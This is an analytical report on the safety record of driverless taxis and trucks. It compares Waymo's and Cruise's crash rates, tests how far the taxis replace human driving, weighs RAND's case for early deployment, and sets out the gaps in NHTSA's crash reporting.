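Waymo's crash record can't be taken to represent the industry's, because Cruise crashed far more often. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies' early driverless service in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes of any severity per million miles. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 after full deployment, both more than four times Waymo's rate. Both companies ran Level 4 systems with state permits, but they differed in their software, sensors, streets and hours, and in how they decided that a release was ready.

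Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without a human supervisor by July 2026, Electrek reports. Human drivers would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, so a fleet that crashed as often as they do would still have a 21% chance of recording none. Zoox began public rides only in 2025 and does not regularly publish the driverless mileage that outsiders would need to calculate a crash rate from its reported collisions.

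Baidu's taxis in China are outside the US reporting system, and there seems to be no public comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets. There seems to be no such comparison for driverless trucks either. Trucks travel mostly on highways and take much longer to stop, so a taxi's record on city streets is very weak evidence of how safe a truck is.

### From crashes per mile to total crashes

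A low crash rate reduces the number of crashes only if the taxis replace human driving. Let T be the taxis' miles, including empty ones, and R the human-driven miles they replace. At Waymo's published rates, injury crashes fall if

0.67 × T < 3.77 × R, so R / T > 18%

Suppose self-driving taxis drive 100 million miles, 40 million of them empty, and have 67 injury crashes. If 60% of the passenger miles would otherwise have been in a human-driven car, the taxis replace 36 million miles of human driving and prevent about 136 crashes, so the total falls by about 69. If only 25% would have been, because most passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, the taxis prevent about 57 crashes and the total rises by about 10. Replacing a bus trip doesn't prevent bus crashes, because the bus still runs. But a taxi that replaces an Uber also replaces the miles its driver would have driven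 empty, which prevents more crashes.

The traffic growth needed for Waymo's taxis to increase injury crashes overall depends on how much human driving they replace. If they replaced all of it, traffic would have to grow by about 460%, but if they replaced 1%, growth of 4.6% would be enough. Waymo's argument that its service could increase crashes overall only by raising total traffic by more than 80% therefore doesn't hold. Waymo also estimates that at four million miles a week it prevents one serious injury crash every eight days, which assumes that every taxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. If only half do, it prevents about one every 18 days.

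An average over past miles is also a poor guide to failures that a whole fleet shares. A faulty update can make every car drive worse at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Waymo's school bus failures began with such an update. At the current rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have about two serious crashes a year. If a faulty update made these crashes 100 times as likely for three days, the fleet would have about two more in that time.

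Self-driving vehicles can also cause harm without crashing. During a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance near the scene, according to the Dallas Observer (2026). Such an event may not appear in crash statistics unless there is a collision, and The Verge's Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Austin keeps its own public list of incidents, which had 31 for 2026 when the Dallas Observer checked. There is no benchmark for how often human drivers delay ambulances, so this harm is hard to weigh against the injuries avoided.

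### RAND's case for not waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked whether the US should allow driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, or wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated many futures, varying how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. In most of these simulations, early release saved more lives than waiting. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite RAND's estimate that releasing the cars at the 10% level could avert about 600,000 US deaths over 35 years.

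The argument has two parts. Small savings start sooner, and cars on the road may improve faster than cars in a laboratory. A simplified model shows how much depends on the second. Suppose human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year on the miles that driverless cars take over. One policy releases the cars now, at 10% safer, and the other waits until they are 90% safer. Deaths prevented over 20 years are:

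| Assumption | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The cars become 90% safer after 10 years either way | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| Without early release, this takes 15 years | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| The early cars are really 10% more dangerous | 32,000 | 36,000 |
| A backlash removes the early cars at once and delays the better ones by 5 years | 18,000 | 36,000 |

Waiting to release self-driving vehicles does great harm if early release speeds up their improvement, but fairly little if it doesn't. Early release may or may not speed up improvement, since developers also learn from simulation and from test drivers.

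The third row is a problem because nobody could distinguish it from the first row in time. By the formula used earlier for small improvements, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths. In practice, a rule that allows release when a vehicle is 10% safer would allow release when the developer believes the vehicle is 10% safer.

Two past crashes are relevant to the fourth row. Teoh and colleagues write that Uber's crash in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes. Waymo continued, though, so a backlash against one company need not stop the others.

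A car 10% safer than the average human driver may still be more dangerous to the pedestrians around it than a sober, attentive driver, because the average includes drunk drivers. RAND's model adds up lives but does not cover who bears the risk or whether that is fair.

Waymo cites the RAND study in its own defence, but it hardly needs to, because its injury record is now far more than 10% better than that of human drivers. The study's argument for early deployment matters more for newcomers, who will ask to deploy before they have a record.

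### Whether the predictions came true

Nobody outside the companies can properly check whether their predicted crash rates were accurate, because neither Waymo nor Zoox has published them. The closest public check is Waymo's 2020 paper, which reported eight events in 6.1 million miles, real or simulated, that were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, or 1.3 per million miles. The rate since then for Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix is 0.30 per million miles, well below even the low end of the earlier figure's 95% interval, 0.57. So the simulations were too pessimistic, or the software improved, or both.

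Developers have predicted average crash rates better than they have predicted specific failures. Waymo's reviews before release did not prevent the school bus failures or the drives into closed freeway lanes, and Zoox's did not prevent the drive into smoke.

Claims about single crashes are even harder to check. Waymo says that a fully attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph, according to Newswav's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. Outsiders would need the car's sensor data and the model behind that claim to test it. The NTSB is still investigating the cause and has made Waymo a party to the investigation.

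### What crash reporting lets outsiders check

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was on within 30 seconds of impact. Waymo links its published figures to these reports and offers its mileage for download, so anyone can repeat its calculations. Outsiders can count other companies' crashes but can't calculate their crash rates.

The reports themselves have several weaknesses:

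- **Thresholds changed.** In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts. A fall in the number of reports after that date is not evidence of safer driving.
- **Companies write the descriptions.** Jang's language model, reading only these texts, recognised just 7 of 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the driverless car had done the hitting.
- **Details are missing.** Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly every description, and some were blank. In Jang's data, 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment had descriptions that never mentioned it and gave no other sign that the crash was reportable.
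- **Towing is misleading.** Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location, separately for trips with and without a human driver, and NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash. Recording whether the car was occupied would settle much of the argument about empty taxis. Researchers could then calculate comparable crash rates for Tesla, Zoox and Waymo without reading hundreds of crash descriptions.
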